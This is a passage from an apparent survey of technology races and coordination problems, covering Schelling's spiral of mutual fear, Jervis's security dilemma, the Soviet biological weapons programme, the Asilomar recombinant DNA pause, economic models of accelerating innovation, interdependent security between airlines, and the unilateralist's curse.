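Suppose, for illustration, that each country starts with a 5% chance of attacking and adds half a point to that chance for every point of danger it sees in the other. The danger rises from 5% to 7.5%, then to 8.75%, and settles at 10%. If each adds 0.9 of a point instead, it settles at 50%. If each adds a full point or more, it keeps rising until somebody attacks. In general, the danger settles when the amounts the two countries add per point, multiplied together, come to less than one. Even then, both countries are in more danger than if neither had reacted, although each reacted reasonably.

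Schelling therefore suggested that a country may gain by visibly giving up its own ability to attack by surprise, or by paying to improve its rival's warning system. In the same way, two business partners who don't quite trust each other may put separate padlocks on their vault, and if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. Agreeing on how readily each side will react is much harder, because an inspector who visits a radar station can't see the orders about what to do when something appears on the screen.

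The model doesn't carry over to technology races unchanged, because a surprise attack takes hours and building a new technology takes years. But a country in such a race also has a warning system, which is its intelligence about rivals. General Groves set a very low threshold for alarm when he refused to rule out a German bomb in 1944.

### Jervis and the security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked why such fears are sometimes severe and sometimes mild. He defined the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the ways a state can make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without making anyone else less safe. But a navy large enough to protect British shipping could also raid any country with a coast.

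Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 on whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, Britain would gain. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built one, they would waste money but otherwise be no worse off. Building therefore looked like the safe choice. The memorandum left out the possibility that neither country would build.

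Much depends on how badly a state is harmed if it holds back and its rival does not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before responding. The two sides then in effect move in turn, which was enough to make both careful in the two-developer example when the danger was 40%. Jervis cites the hydrogen bomb decision, where the two camps disagreed about how safe a state would be if its rival cheated.

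He then combines two features of military technology: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether offensive weapons look different from defensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | The most dangerous case. Peaceful states arm like aggressors and have reason to strike first. Example: land-based missiles that each side could destroy on the ground | Arming alarms others, but it protects a state more than it threatens them. Jervis thinks most of history is closest to this |
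| **Weapons look different** | Peaceful states can arm without frightening anyone, and they get some warning of an attack, but attacking may still pay. Example: missile submarines, if navies could easily find them | The safest case. Example: missile submarines that navies cannot find |

Leaders' beliefs about technology can matter more than the technology itself. Before 1914, European governments thought that attackers had a big advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive preparations. Jervis thinks they were wrong, and that a better understanding would have put Europe in the safest of the four cases. But he also says that the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had realised how vulnerable their bombers were, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first.

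New inventions can also move states from one case to another. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker needs more than one missile to be sure of destroying an enemy missile in its silo, so attacking first is unattractive. If each carries several warheads that can be aimed separately, one missile may destroy several enemy missiles. Jervis warned that such weapons could recreate the most dangerous case. Faster technical change makes this problem worse too, because rivals must keep reassessing which case they are in.

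The theory mainly describes states that are content with what they have and arm out of fear. It is less useful for explaining a state that expects to gain by cheating. The Soviet Union might have run its biological weapons programme for either reason.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Biological weapons seem to fit Jervis's most dangerous case. Much of the knowledge and equipment needed to protect people from a disease would also help someone spread it, and a defender has to prepare for many diseases while an attacker needs only one. In 1946, two of President Truman's advisers told him that the United States must be ready to wage biological as well as atomic war if necessary, according to slides from CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland. Under the theory of mutual fear, neither superpower would have been willing to give up these weapons alone.

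On 25 November 1969 the United States renounced biological weapons. Cross (2021) gives much of the credit to the biologist Matthew Meselson, whose reports reached President Nixon through Henry Kissinger, Nixon's adviser and a former colleague of Meselson's. Jervis's point about how much a state stands to lose if it is cheated helps to explain why this was possible. The United States kept its nuclear weapons, which could deter a biological attack as well as any other, so it could stop without knowing whether the Soviet Union would.

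Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, separate from the harder problem of chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) notes that in the process the two countries removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site inspections. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It banned the development and possession of biological weapons but gave states no way to check on one another.

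At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a huge expansion of the country's programme. Molecular genetics was developing quickly, and the aim was to use it for purposes that weapons scientists in both countries had previously pursued by older methods. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities. Some belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, a new organisation that was civilian in name only. The disguise was plausible because useful and harmful work were so close together, as von Neumann had said of technology in general.

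The new genetics affected Soviet research more than the arsenal. In 1990 the stockpiles still consisted of strains without genetic modification. The Soviet programme may have gained more from American research, even after the United States abandoned its own programme. According to Leitenberg, virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in American work before 1969, and the American defence department had been extremely careless about what it published.

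#### Did Soviet leaders think the Americans were cheating?

The Soviets had some reason to believe that the United States had a secret offensive programme. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After the 1969 announcement they sent messages through a double agent claiming that such a programme still existed. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. The Soviet Union decided to expand its own programme about six months later.

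Historians have not settled how much the false stories mattered. Leitenberg's history of the programme, written with Raymond Zilinskas, suggests that they may have fuelled the Soviet effort, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (*Bangor Daily News*, 2012). At the least, according to the article, officials seem to have increased production of one weapon in the mistaken belief that the Americans were making it too. But in 2014, after interviewing Soviet officials and senior scientists from the programme, Leitenberg concluded that the disinformation had not affected the decision to violate the treaty on a massive scale. He also found no reference to it in the Central Committee documents he had obtained.

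These positions are compatible, because a false belief could have raised the output of one weapon without causing the whole expansion. The absence of this belief from the documents is weak evidence about 1971, since they date from 1986 to 1992. The interviews are stronger evidence, because people who had broken a treaty would have found American cheating a convenient excuse, and Leitenberg evidently didn't come away thinking that it had been their reason. Soviet intelligence also never found an American programme between 1971 and 1992, because there wasn't one. Two decades of finding nothing should have weakened the belief, although Groves had shown that an official can discount that kind of evidence for a long time.

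#### Institutions and military advantage

Fear of a rival doesn't explain how the programme started either. It began in 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had one. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, the head of the Soviet chemical warfare agency recommended it after early animal tests persuaded him that such weapons were feasible. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of the weapons, and the Soviet Union read even that as a promise not to use them first.

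The Soviet programme may have had a military motive. It included plants that could begin large-scale production within a year if the government expected a major war with the United States. If the Americans had really stopped their own programme, a Soviet arsenal would have been an advantage that nobody could match quickly, which is the temptation in a prisoner's dilemma. But the weapons would have been of little use against the United States itself, because the delivery systems could reach no part of it except Alaska. The likely targets were therefore in Europe and China.

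The evidence for institutional interest is better, at least as an explanation of why the programme lasted. Leitenberg attributes its survival to a small group of senior scientists in the Academy of Sciences, a directorate of the General Staff and officials of the commission that ran military industry. These people had budgets and careers at stake, and few outsiders knew enough to question them. By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing a proposal to destroy the stockpiles but keep everything else. Military officials habitually lied about the programme to the Politburo and to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader.

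The West obtained good evidence only when the director of one of the main laboratories defected to Britain in October 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, British and American leaders and diplomats raised the matter with Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it. In 1992, under American pressure, his successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that it had existed and had continued until March of that year. He promised to abolish it but left the same military officials in charge. By September further defectors had convinced Britain and the United States that the work was continuing, and Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to visits. Talks on how to arrange the visits collapsed in 1996, and the three main laboratories were still closed in 2014.

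Fear probably had a minor part in the Soviet decision, and Schelling's spiral describes the case badly. There wasn't much of a race, because the United States had ended its programme and, for most of the period, didn't know that the Soviet Union still had one. Von Neumann's argument about bans fits better. With no one to enforce the treaty and every reason to think that cheating would stay hidden, the Soviet Union cheated from the day the treaty came into force. But von Neumann was too pessimistic about the United States, which stopped without a world authority to make it and did not start again when it learned what the Soviet Union had done.

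### The pause in recombinant DNA research

While the Soviet programme was expanding, biologists elsewhere tried a voluntary pause in work on the same new genetics. In the early 1970s researchers in California learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms and copy them in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other American scientists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments, mainly those that might make common bacteria dangerous to people. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger, but that a few experiments should still wait. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much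 of the American research, turned this agreement into formal guidelines in 1976.

No breach of the pause came to light during those seven months. Szilard had failed to get a similar agreement among physicists in 1939, and a few differences may explain why this one held. Berg's letter, unlike Szilard's plan, came from leaders of the field, some of whom were giving up their own experiments. It was also public, so each laboratory knew the others had read it. The danger was more immediate than a bomb had seemed in 1939, because an accident with altered bacteria would probably harm the experimenter and the people in the next room first. Each laboratory therefore had some reason to be careful whatever its rivals did.

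Cheating would also have brought little reward. Biologists gain from an experiment by publishing it, and publishing a forbidden one would have revealed the violation to colleagues and funding agencies. A laboratory that kept to the pause while another broke it would have lost a few months on a few kinds of experiment. In Jervis's terms, a party that was cheated would have lost little and could easily have detected the cheating. Cheating was harder to detect in the Soviet case because the weapons scientists had no need to publish.

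So the pause is good evidence that researchers can coordinate when restraint is brief, visible and requires little sacrifice, but weak evidence that they can do so when restraint is harder. Even at Asilomar, James Watson argued against regulation, though he had signed the letter. Some participants may have accepted rules mainly because they expected legislators to impose worse ones, and lawyers at the meeting warned participants that they could be liable for accidents.

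Restraint became harder as the potential rewards grew. Companies began to enter the field in 1976, and several groups were soon competing to copy the gene for insulin. In early 1977 one group, at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified as safe. The group later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved alternative. Over the next few years the authorities relaxed the guidelines, mostly because the feared accidents had not happened and new studies suggested the original estimates of danger were too high.

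The organisers of Asilomar had kept biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended, but the agreement worked because biologists wanted to publish, so it could do little about a programme whose scientists worked in secret.

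## Models of technology that builds on earlier technology, 1995 to 2026

The atomic bomb and recombinant DNA both came from a quick series of discoveries, each of which made the next possible. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond argued that technology in general develops this way. He called the process autocatalytic and thought it helped explain why Eurasian societies were so far ahead in technology by 1492.

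Diamond gave two reasons why technology builds on earlier technology. First, people usually have to solve simple problems before hard ones. Ironworking needs hotter furnaces than bronze, and smiths in China and the Fertile Crescent had worked bronze for some 2,000 years before iron became common there. Second, people can combine inventions. A clay disk from Phaistos in Crete, dated to about 1700 BC, has signs punched with ready-made stamps, some 3,000 years before Gutenberg. The technique did not spread. Gutenberg had paper, good alloys, screw presses, oil-based ink and an alphabet with few letters, while the maker of the disk had nothing as useful to combine with the stamps.

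Societies can also abandon technology. On Diamond's account, Japan had more and better guns than any other country in 1600, then nearly gave them up because its warrior class despised them. Diamond overstates how far Japan abandoned guns, since farmers kept many for driving off animals. Some European rulers disliked guns just as much, but any country that gave them up would soon have been overrun by its neighbours. Rivalry can therefore make an invention hard to abandon, even where it doesn't speed up invention.

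### Technologies as building blocks

In *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, Arthur describes what engineers built from the triode, a vacuum tube with three electrodes. In 1911 and 1912, several engineers combined it with other circuit parts to make an amplifier. A slightly different combination gave an oscillator, which produces a pure radio wave, and further combinations led to modern transmitters and receivers. The triode could also act as a switch, and engineers combined switches into logic circuits and logic circuits into early computers.

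Arthur claims that every new technology arises from earlier ones in this way. He considers penicillin as a possible exception, since it began with a natural effect of a mould, and replies that turning it into a medicine required existing methods of isolating, purifying and delivering the active substance. This is true, but if every process that helped counts as a parent, it is hard to imagine an exception, and Arthur admits that deciding which parents are important is partly a matter of taste. The claim would also hold at any rate of invention, even one new technology per century.

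Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, tested the more specific idea that complex technologies appear only after simpler ones that were useful in their own right. Their program started with one kind of logic gate. At each step it randomly wired together up to twelve existing circuits and compared the result with a list of needs, such as adding two numbers. If a new circuit met a need better than the existing ones, or with fewer components, the program kept it and could use it as a component in later circuits.

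Within 250,000 steps, the program produced a circuit that adds two four-bit numbers (up to 15 each). It found an eight-bit adder within 64,000 steps when given a shorter list of needs, limited to those that seemed useful for building adders. The number of possible functions with as many inputs and outputs as an eight-bit adder has more than 177,000 digits, so a blind search would almost certainly have failed.

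Arthur and Polak then removed the "full adder", which adds two single bits and a carry, from the short list of needs. This time the program didn't find even a two-bit adder in a million steps. It could still have wired up a full adder by luck, but it would have discarded the circuit unless it helped meet another need on the list.

So the program needed both a stock of components and a series of useful tasks of gradually increasing difficulty, which Arthur and Polak supplied themselves. When they replaced the intermediate tasks with random functions, the program did worse. In a real economy, customers and governments supply many of the intermediate needs, as when radio created a demand for the amplifiers that radar later used. But some technologies may have no useful intermediate steps leading to them.

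With the broad list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to find even a four-bit adder. Runs with the short list were much faster but left a narrower range of parts for later use. A crash programme for a single weapon may involve a similar trade-off.

### How strongly existing ideas help

Economists who study growth put the question of strength into one equation. Let *A* be the stock of ideas, and suppose that research effort is constant. Then

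d*A*/d*t* = *aA*^φ,

where *a* is a positive constant and the exponent φ (phi) measures how much the existing stock helps or hinders the production of new ideas. If φ is 0, new ideas arrive at the same rate however many there are already. If φ is positive, a larger stock brings more new ideas per year. If φ is negative, each idea makes the next one harder to find, perhaps because people found the easy ones first.

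The growth rate, which is the yearly addition divided by the stock, is *aA*^(φ−1). As the stock grows, this rate falls if φ is below 1, stays constant if φ is 1, and rises if φ is above 1. The table shows a stock that starts at 1 and initially grows at 2% a year.

| φ | Stock after 50 years | Growth rate after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.7 | 0.7% |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.0% |
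| 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.0% |
| 2 | infinite | infinite |

In the last row, φ is 2, so the growth rate is proportional to the stock and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. In general, if φ is above 1 and the initial growth rate is *g*, the stock becomes infinite after 1/((φ − 1)*g*) years. For the same *g*, that is 100 years if φ is 1.5 and 500 if φ is 1.1. Since nothing real becomes infinite, an equation with φ above 1 must stop being accurate before then, but we can't use the equation to work out when.

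People who say that technology "accelerates" may mean that there are more inventions each year than the year before, which requires only that φ be above 0. Or they may mean that the percentage growth rate is rising, which requires φ above 1 unless research effort is also growing. The term "autocatalytic development" covers both. If φ is 0.5 and research effort is constant, existing technology helps to produce new technology, but the percentage growth rate still falls.

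In 1990 Paul Romer published an influential model in which φ is 1. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that this doesn't fit the data. The number of scientists and engineers in research and development in the United States had risen about fivefold since 1950. If φ were 1, growth should also have risen about fivefold, but productivity growth had been flat or falling. Jones concluded that φ is below 1, which means growth can continue at a steady rate only if research effort keeps increasing. For example, if φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, the stock of ideas eventually grows by 2% a year.

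### Counting combinations

Combining ideas seems to imply a much higher φ. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman compared research to plant breeding, where an agricultural station crosses existing varieties to get new ones and then crosses those. In his model, each new idea can pair with every older one, so ten ideas make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950, and 1,000 make almost half a million. If a fixed share of the pairs succeeded at no cost, the growth rate would keep rising.

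But Weitzman assumed that turning a possible idea into a usable one takes resources. If an economy doubles in size, it can develop roughly twice as many possible ideas, but the number of possible pairs of ideas roughly quadruples. Eventually there are far more promising ideas than anyone can work on. Growth is then limited by the capacity to develop ideas, and the economy settles at a steady growth rate that depends on how much it invests and how much development costs.

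Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2024), in *The TAP equation*, study a model without this limit. TAP stands for the "theory of the adjacent possible", Stuart Kauffman's idea that what can appear next depends on what already exists. (The simulated economy of Hordijk and Kauffman grew by a version of the same rule.) If *M* is the number of items at step *t*, the equation is

*M*(*t*+1) = *M*(*t*)(1 − μ) + Σ α*ᵢ* × (number of ways to choose *i* items from *M*(*t*)).

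Here μ is the share of items that disappear at each step, and α*ᵢ* is the chance that a combination of *i* items gives something new. The sum covers pairs, triples and so on up to the combination of all items.

In the simplest case, items combine only in pairs, 1% of pairs succeed, and no items are lost. *M* items form *M*(*M* − 1)/2 pairs, so each step adds 0.01 × *M*(*M* − 1)/2 items, a growth rate of 0.5% × (*M* − 1).

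| Items | Pairs | New items in the next step | Growth in that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.45 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 49.5 | 49.5% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4,995 | about 500% |

This is nearly the same as setting φ to 2. Starting from ten items, the total reaches 69 after 20 steps and passes a million seven steps later. Growth is far faster when larger combinations are allowed. If every possible combination succeeds, 2 items become 3, then 7, then 127, and then about 10^38.

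Cortês and colleagues find that most changes to the equation affect only when the explosion happens. If the model starts with two items and combinations of every size have equal chances of success, the explosion comes after 85 steps at a success rate of 1% and after about 7,800 at 0.01%. Losses can prevent the explosion only if they are large enough to drive the stock to zero. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) presents an earlier version of the model that includes chance, in which a system near the balance point may either explode or fall to zero.

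One of their variants also lets single items improve without combining. The stock of items then grows at a steady 1% per step for about 210 steps, with almost no sign of what is coming, and then explodes. Cortês and colleagues warn that if environmental damage follows such an equation, its timing would be impossible to predict and the consequences could be grave. The lack of early signs also makes the warning very hard to test. An economy that has grown steadily for 150 years fits this variant, but it would also fit if no explosion were ever going to happen.

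The equation also recounts the same combinations at every step, a weakness that Cortês and colleagues point out. Correcting for this made little difference in the case they could solve, where every combination succeeds, but it makes a big difference in the pairs-only case. Suppose each pair gets one try, with a 1% chance of success. Ten items then yield about half an invention on average, and the process dies out. Like a chain reaction in uranium, the process keeps going only if each new item leads on average to more than one further item. At a 1% success rate, this requires about 100 existing items to pair it with. Whether a field takes off may therefore depend on how many parts it already has, and it can stay below the threshold for a long time.

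Weitzman's limit is probably the main reason real economies don't follow the table, because trying a combination takes people, equipment and time. Most combinations are also useless. And the number of inventions is a poor measure of how good they are, since people mostly want the best design for a purpose.

Jones showed in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) how much this last point can matter. In his model, roughly, trying a thousand times as many combinations always improves the best one by the same amount. Ten ingredients make about a thousand combinations, 20 about a million and 30 about a billion, so each extra ten ingredients brings the same improvement. Progress is therefore steady even though the number of combinations explodes, and growth is exponential only if the number of ingredients grows exponentially. Progress would be faster if very good combinations were more common than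 he assumes.

### The evidence from patents

*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) examined United States patents from 1790 to 2010. The patent office gives each patent one or more codes, from a list of about 161,000, for the technologies that make it new. When the office adds a code, it also reclassifies older patents. In the study, 77% of patents had at least two codes. The share with only one fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12% by the end of the period.

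About 60% of patents introduced a combination of technology codes that no earlier patent had used, and this share hardly changed in nearly two centuries. New codes became much rarer after about 1870, while the numbers of patents and new combinations kept growing together. Most invention since then has therefore combined technologies that the patent office already recognised. The way examiners draw up categories could explain some of the slowdown in new codes, but probably not all of these figures.

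The same data show that the pairs-only equation predicts far too many inventions. The 161,000 codes make about 13 billion pairs. With a success rate of 1%, the next step would bring 130 million inventions, but the United States had granted fewer than 8 million patents by 2010. Fewer than one pair in 2,000 can have appeared in a patent. Youn and colleagues suggest that habits, skills and markets keep inventors on certain paths, and that many combinations, such as an espresso-making toothbrush, would be useless. Inventors won't run out of combinations soon, which fits Weitzman's model, but the data don't show how many of the untried ones are any good.

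Researchers have also studied whether progress in one field helps another. Napolitano and colleagues mapped a patent network and found a self-reinforcing set of fields that grew from about 10% of all patents in the early 1980s to almost 80% in the 2000s. By then it included just over half of the fields. The set was almost entirely chemistry at first, and electrical technologies later became central. By 2011 the average field in the set had ten times as many patents as the average field outside it, compared with twice as many at the start. The causation could partly run the other way, if growing fields are more likely to develop links and so join the set.

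Anton Pichler, François Lafond and Doyne Farmer used a stricter test in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (2020). They used US patents from 1836 to 2017 to test whether growth in the fields a technology draws on helps forecast its own growth. Including those fields improved forecasts by about 20% on average compared with looking at each field alone, using only information available at the time. The improvement was 28% when the forecasts also used the future growth of those fields. Forecasts of data the model hasn't seen are better evidence than a pattern found afterwards, although a shared cause, such as government money going to several related fields at once, could produce some of the effect.

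Together, these studies strongly support the claim that technologies combine, and give fairly good support to the claim that progress in one field helps others. Neither claim establishes the value of φ, because technologies can help one another while the remaining problems get harder.

*On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014) comes closer to estimating φ. It plots the number of new US patents each year against the total so far, and finds different exponents in different periods. The exponent was 1 during the industrial revolution, which gives exponential growth. It was about 1/2 in a period that included the two world wars and the Great Depression, and 3/2 after 1980, which would make the total infinite in a finite time.

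Later data don't support the last figure. The patent office issued patent number 9 million in April 2015 and number 10 million in June 2018, a little over three years later. With an exponent of 3/2, going from 11 million to 12 million should have taken about 2.4 years, but it took just over three, from May 2021 to June 2024. The rise after 1980 also coincided with court decisions that made patents easier to enforce and extended them to software, so some of it probably had legal rather than technological causes.

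### Whether progress as a whole accelerates

Growth has clearly sped up over thousands of years. Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Technology*, test a combinatorial model against 2,000 years of global output, and *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) fits similar models to population, output and US patents. The models reproduce the general shape, a long slow rise followed by a steep one. This is weak evidence that combining technologies caused the speedup, because other mechanisms produce the same shape and estimates of output before about 1800 are rough and rely heavily on population estimates.

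The economist Michael Kremer proposed one such mechanism in 1993. Better technology feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. If population grows in proportion to technology, and ideas in proportion to population, this feedback raises the effective φ by 1, for example from 0.5 to 1.5. Kremer found that for most of history, population grew faster as it got larger. He also pointed out that after rising seas cut off Australia and Tasmania at the end of the ice age, the places with fewer people ended up with simpler technology. Diamond makes a similar argument about the size of continents.

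An earlier paper shows the danger of extending such a curve. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation to two thousand years of population estimates and calculated that the number of people would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The equation fitted the past well and stayed accurate for a few years. Then the growth rate peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s, as people began to have fewer children. It is now below 1%, and the population is a little over 8 billion. The loop depended on technology leading to more people, which it no longer did in the same way.

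Since then growth has depended more on moving people into research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research it takes to sustain a given rate of progress. They divided spending on research by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. In the United States this number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen somewhat. Growth per researcher has therefore fallen by a factor of about 41, halving roughly every 13 years.

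National totals may mislead, because research could be spreading over more and more products. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" therefore also looks at single technologies, including crops, medicines and computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a trend known as Moore's law. Keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as at the start.

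Their estimate of φ for the whole economy is about −2, so each time productivity doubles, keeping the same growth rate takes roughly eight or nine times as much research. For chips φ is about 0.8, so each doubling of density adds only about 15% to the research needed for the next one. The research needed rose 18-fold because density doubled so many times. Chips come close to the exponential case, but their φ is still below 1.

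One good objection is that racing can lower the measured productivity of research without making ideas harder to find. If two firms each hire a hundred researchers to look for the same discovery, the number of researchers doubles without producing more discoveries. Another objection is that productivity statistics reflect much besides ideas, such as changes in competition and in how quickly firms adopt new methods.

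Teresa Fort and colleagues argue for the second point in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), which follows patenting by American firms over 46 years. They find that patents per researcher have risen, that high-quality patenting shows little general decline, and that the link between a firm's patents and its growth has been fairly stable. Growth unrelated to patents is what has declined. If this is right, Bloom and his co-authors have misidentified the source of the problem. But patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, and better patenting hasn't sped up overall growth, so the result supports a moderate φ more than a φ above 1.

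Evidence that individual discoveries have become less important is weaker than it first looked. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that papers had become much less "disruptive" since 1945, and patents since 1976, meaning that later work was less likely to cite them without also citing the earlier work they cited. Vincent Holst and colleagues replied in 2024 that much of the decline came from records with missing reference lists, which score as highly disruptive and are more common among older documents.

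Thomas Philippon goes further than Bloom and his co-authors. He argues in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity in the United States and many other countries has followed a straight line more closely than an exponential curve, rising by about the same amount each year. If research effort had been constant, that would mean a φ of 0. Since effort was rising, φ would have to be below 0.

On balance, this evidence is against a φ above 1 for the economy as a whole over the past century, when people did the research. It is weaker evidence about individual fields, where races take place, and about a world in which technology can again add to the number of researchers. That possibility is why economists are interested in AI that does AI research.

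Chips show how a field can keep up an exponential pace while its problems get harder. Better computers helped engineers design the next generation of chips, but keeping to Moore's law, the trend Gordon Moore forecast in 1965, still took many more researchers. Firms paid for those researchers partly because they expected their rivals to keep up with the trend. From the 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps of what each generation would have to achieve, and Moore came to regard the trend as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

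## Risk analysis when several parties can cause the same harm, 2003 to 2022

Chip firms spent heavily on research partly because they expected their rivals to do the same. Such expectations can also affect how much a firm spends on safety. In the early 2000s the economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal worked out when this happens, using airline baggage as their main example. An airline that screens every bag it checks in can still lose a plane because another airline didn't screen a bag that was later transferred. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland. The bag containing it had started in Malta and reached the flight in London by way of Frankfurt, and nobody inspected it in Frankfurt or London.

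### Paying for safety when others may not

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal 2002, published in a journal in 2003) describes two identical airlines. Without screening, an airline has a probability *p* of losing a plane to a bomb it loaded itself, and a probability *q* of passing a bomb to its partner. A loss costs *L*. Screening costs *c* and removes an airline's risk from bombs it loads itself, but airlines don't have time to check transferred bags, so the airline is still exposed to bombs from its partner.

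If the partner screens, screening costs *c* and not screening costs *pL* on average, so an airline should screen if *c* is below *pL*. If the partner doesn't screen, the average cost is *c* + *qL* with screening and *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* without it, because the partner's bomb matters only if the airline hasn't already lost the plane to its own. Subtracting *qL* from both costs shows that screening is worthwhile only if *c* is below *pL* − *pqL*, or *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. An unprotected partner therefore makes protection worth less, because the partner's bomb will sometimes destroy the plane anyway.

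Suppose *p* is 20%, *q* is 30% and *L* is 1,000. The two limits are then 200 and 140. The table gives an airline's average cost when screening costs 170.

| | Partner screens | Partner does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline screens** | 170 | 470 |
| **Airline does not screen** | 200 | 440 |

An engineer could not give a single figure for the risk of flying without screening, because it is 20% if the partner airline screens and 44% if it doesn't. Whether an airline should screen also depends on its partner. If screening costs between 140 and 200, the airlines have a coordination problem. At 170, an airline should screen if it thinks its partner is more likely than not to screen. At 190, it has to be more than 83% sure. Between 200 and 440, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither airline screens.

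This result depends on the assumption that a second disaster does no further harm. If two bombs did twice the damage of one, screening would save *pL* whatever the partner did, and expectations wouldn't affect the choice. The assumption is most reasonable for disasters so bad that a second one would hardly matter, so it is for the worst dangers that a careless partner most weakens the case for care. (In the two-developer example, this is why speeding up added nine points of risk instead of ten when the rival was already fast.)

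The number of parties matters more for some dangers than for others. A suspicious bag goes to only one other airline, so with a great many unprotected airlines the lower limit in this example rises slightly, from 140 to about 148. But a computer virus can spread from any machine to all the others. If each unprotected machine has its own 30% chance of infecting yours, protection is worth buying at up to 140 with one such machine, 48 with four, and 8 with nine. A technology whose accidents could harm everyone is more like the computer network than the airlines.

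A few parties can sometimes change the outcome for the rest. If one airline can screen for 130, it will do so whatever its partner does, and the partner, whose cost is 170, will follow. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, study this kind of cascade among parties that differ. Their later *Interdependent Security: A General Model* identifies the smallest group that can tip everyone else into protecting themselves. That group may have to be large. In a network of ten machines where protection costs 100, eight owners would have to commit before the last two found it worthwhile. A fine can also lead parties to protect themselves. For the two airlines with a cost of 170, any fine above 30 for not screening makes screening the better choice whatever the other airline does.

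The basic model treats *p* and *q* as fixed. That suits accidents better than terrorism, since a terrorist who learns that one airline screens bags may try another. The model also assumes that all parties know the probabilities, but developers of a new technology have to estimate them, and their estimates will differ.

### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement can be dangerous even without rivalry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider parties who all want what is best for everyone and differ only in their judgement of what that is. They imagine twenty countries, each able to cool the planet by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would be a mistake, but the other country disagrees and cools the planet anyway. A real case is Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to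 Australia in 1859, believing they could do little harm, when many other people could have introduced them but hadn't.

If each of ten parties has an independent 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that all ten refrain is 0.95^10, or about 60%. So there is about a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead. If one party is certain to abstain, that chance falls only to about 37%.

Bostrom and his co-authors derive such probabilities from estimation errors. Each party's estimate is the true value of the project plus a random error, and the party acts if its estimate is positive. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single party has a 16% chance of mistakenly acting. With four parties, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. Although no party is biased towards action, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, just as the winner of an auction tends to be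 the bidder who most overestimated the prize. When each party has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides, so the outcome is biased towards inaction.

The calculation assumes that the parties err independently, but parties who read the same studies and hire from the same universities will often make the same mistakes. If ten parties with a 5% chance of error always erred together, the chance of a wrong decision would stay at 5%. Real groups fall between these two cases, so 40% is close to a worst case.

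Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which a party in this position should become less willing to act alone. The parties could vote, or agree on a joint decision as biologists did before Asilomar. Letting the tallest person decide would also remove the bias, but it wouldn't make the decision any wiser. A party can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by asking what the project is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it. In one of their examples, where the project is as likely to be good as bad, a party should act only if its own estimate exceeds half a standard deviation when there are two parties, or a full standard deviation when there are four. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* adds that people often wrongly assume the curse afflicts any group of agents.

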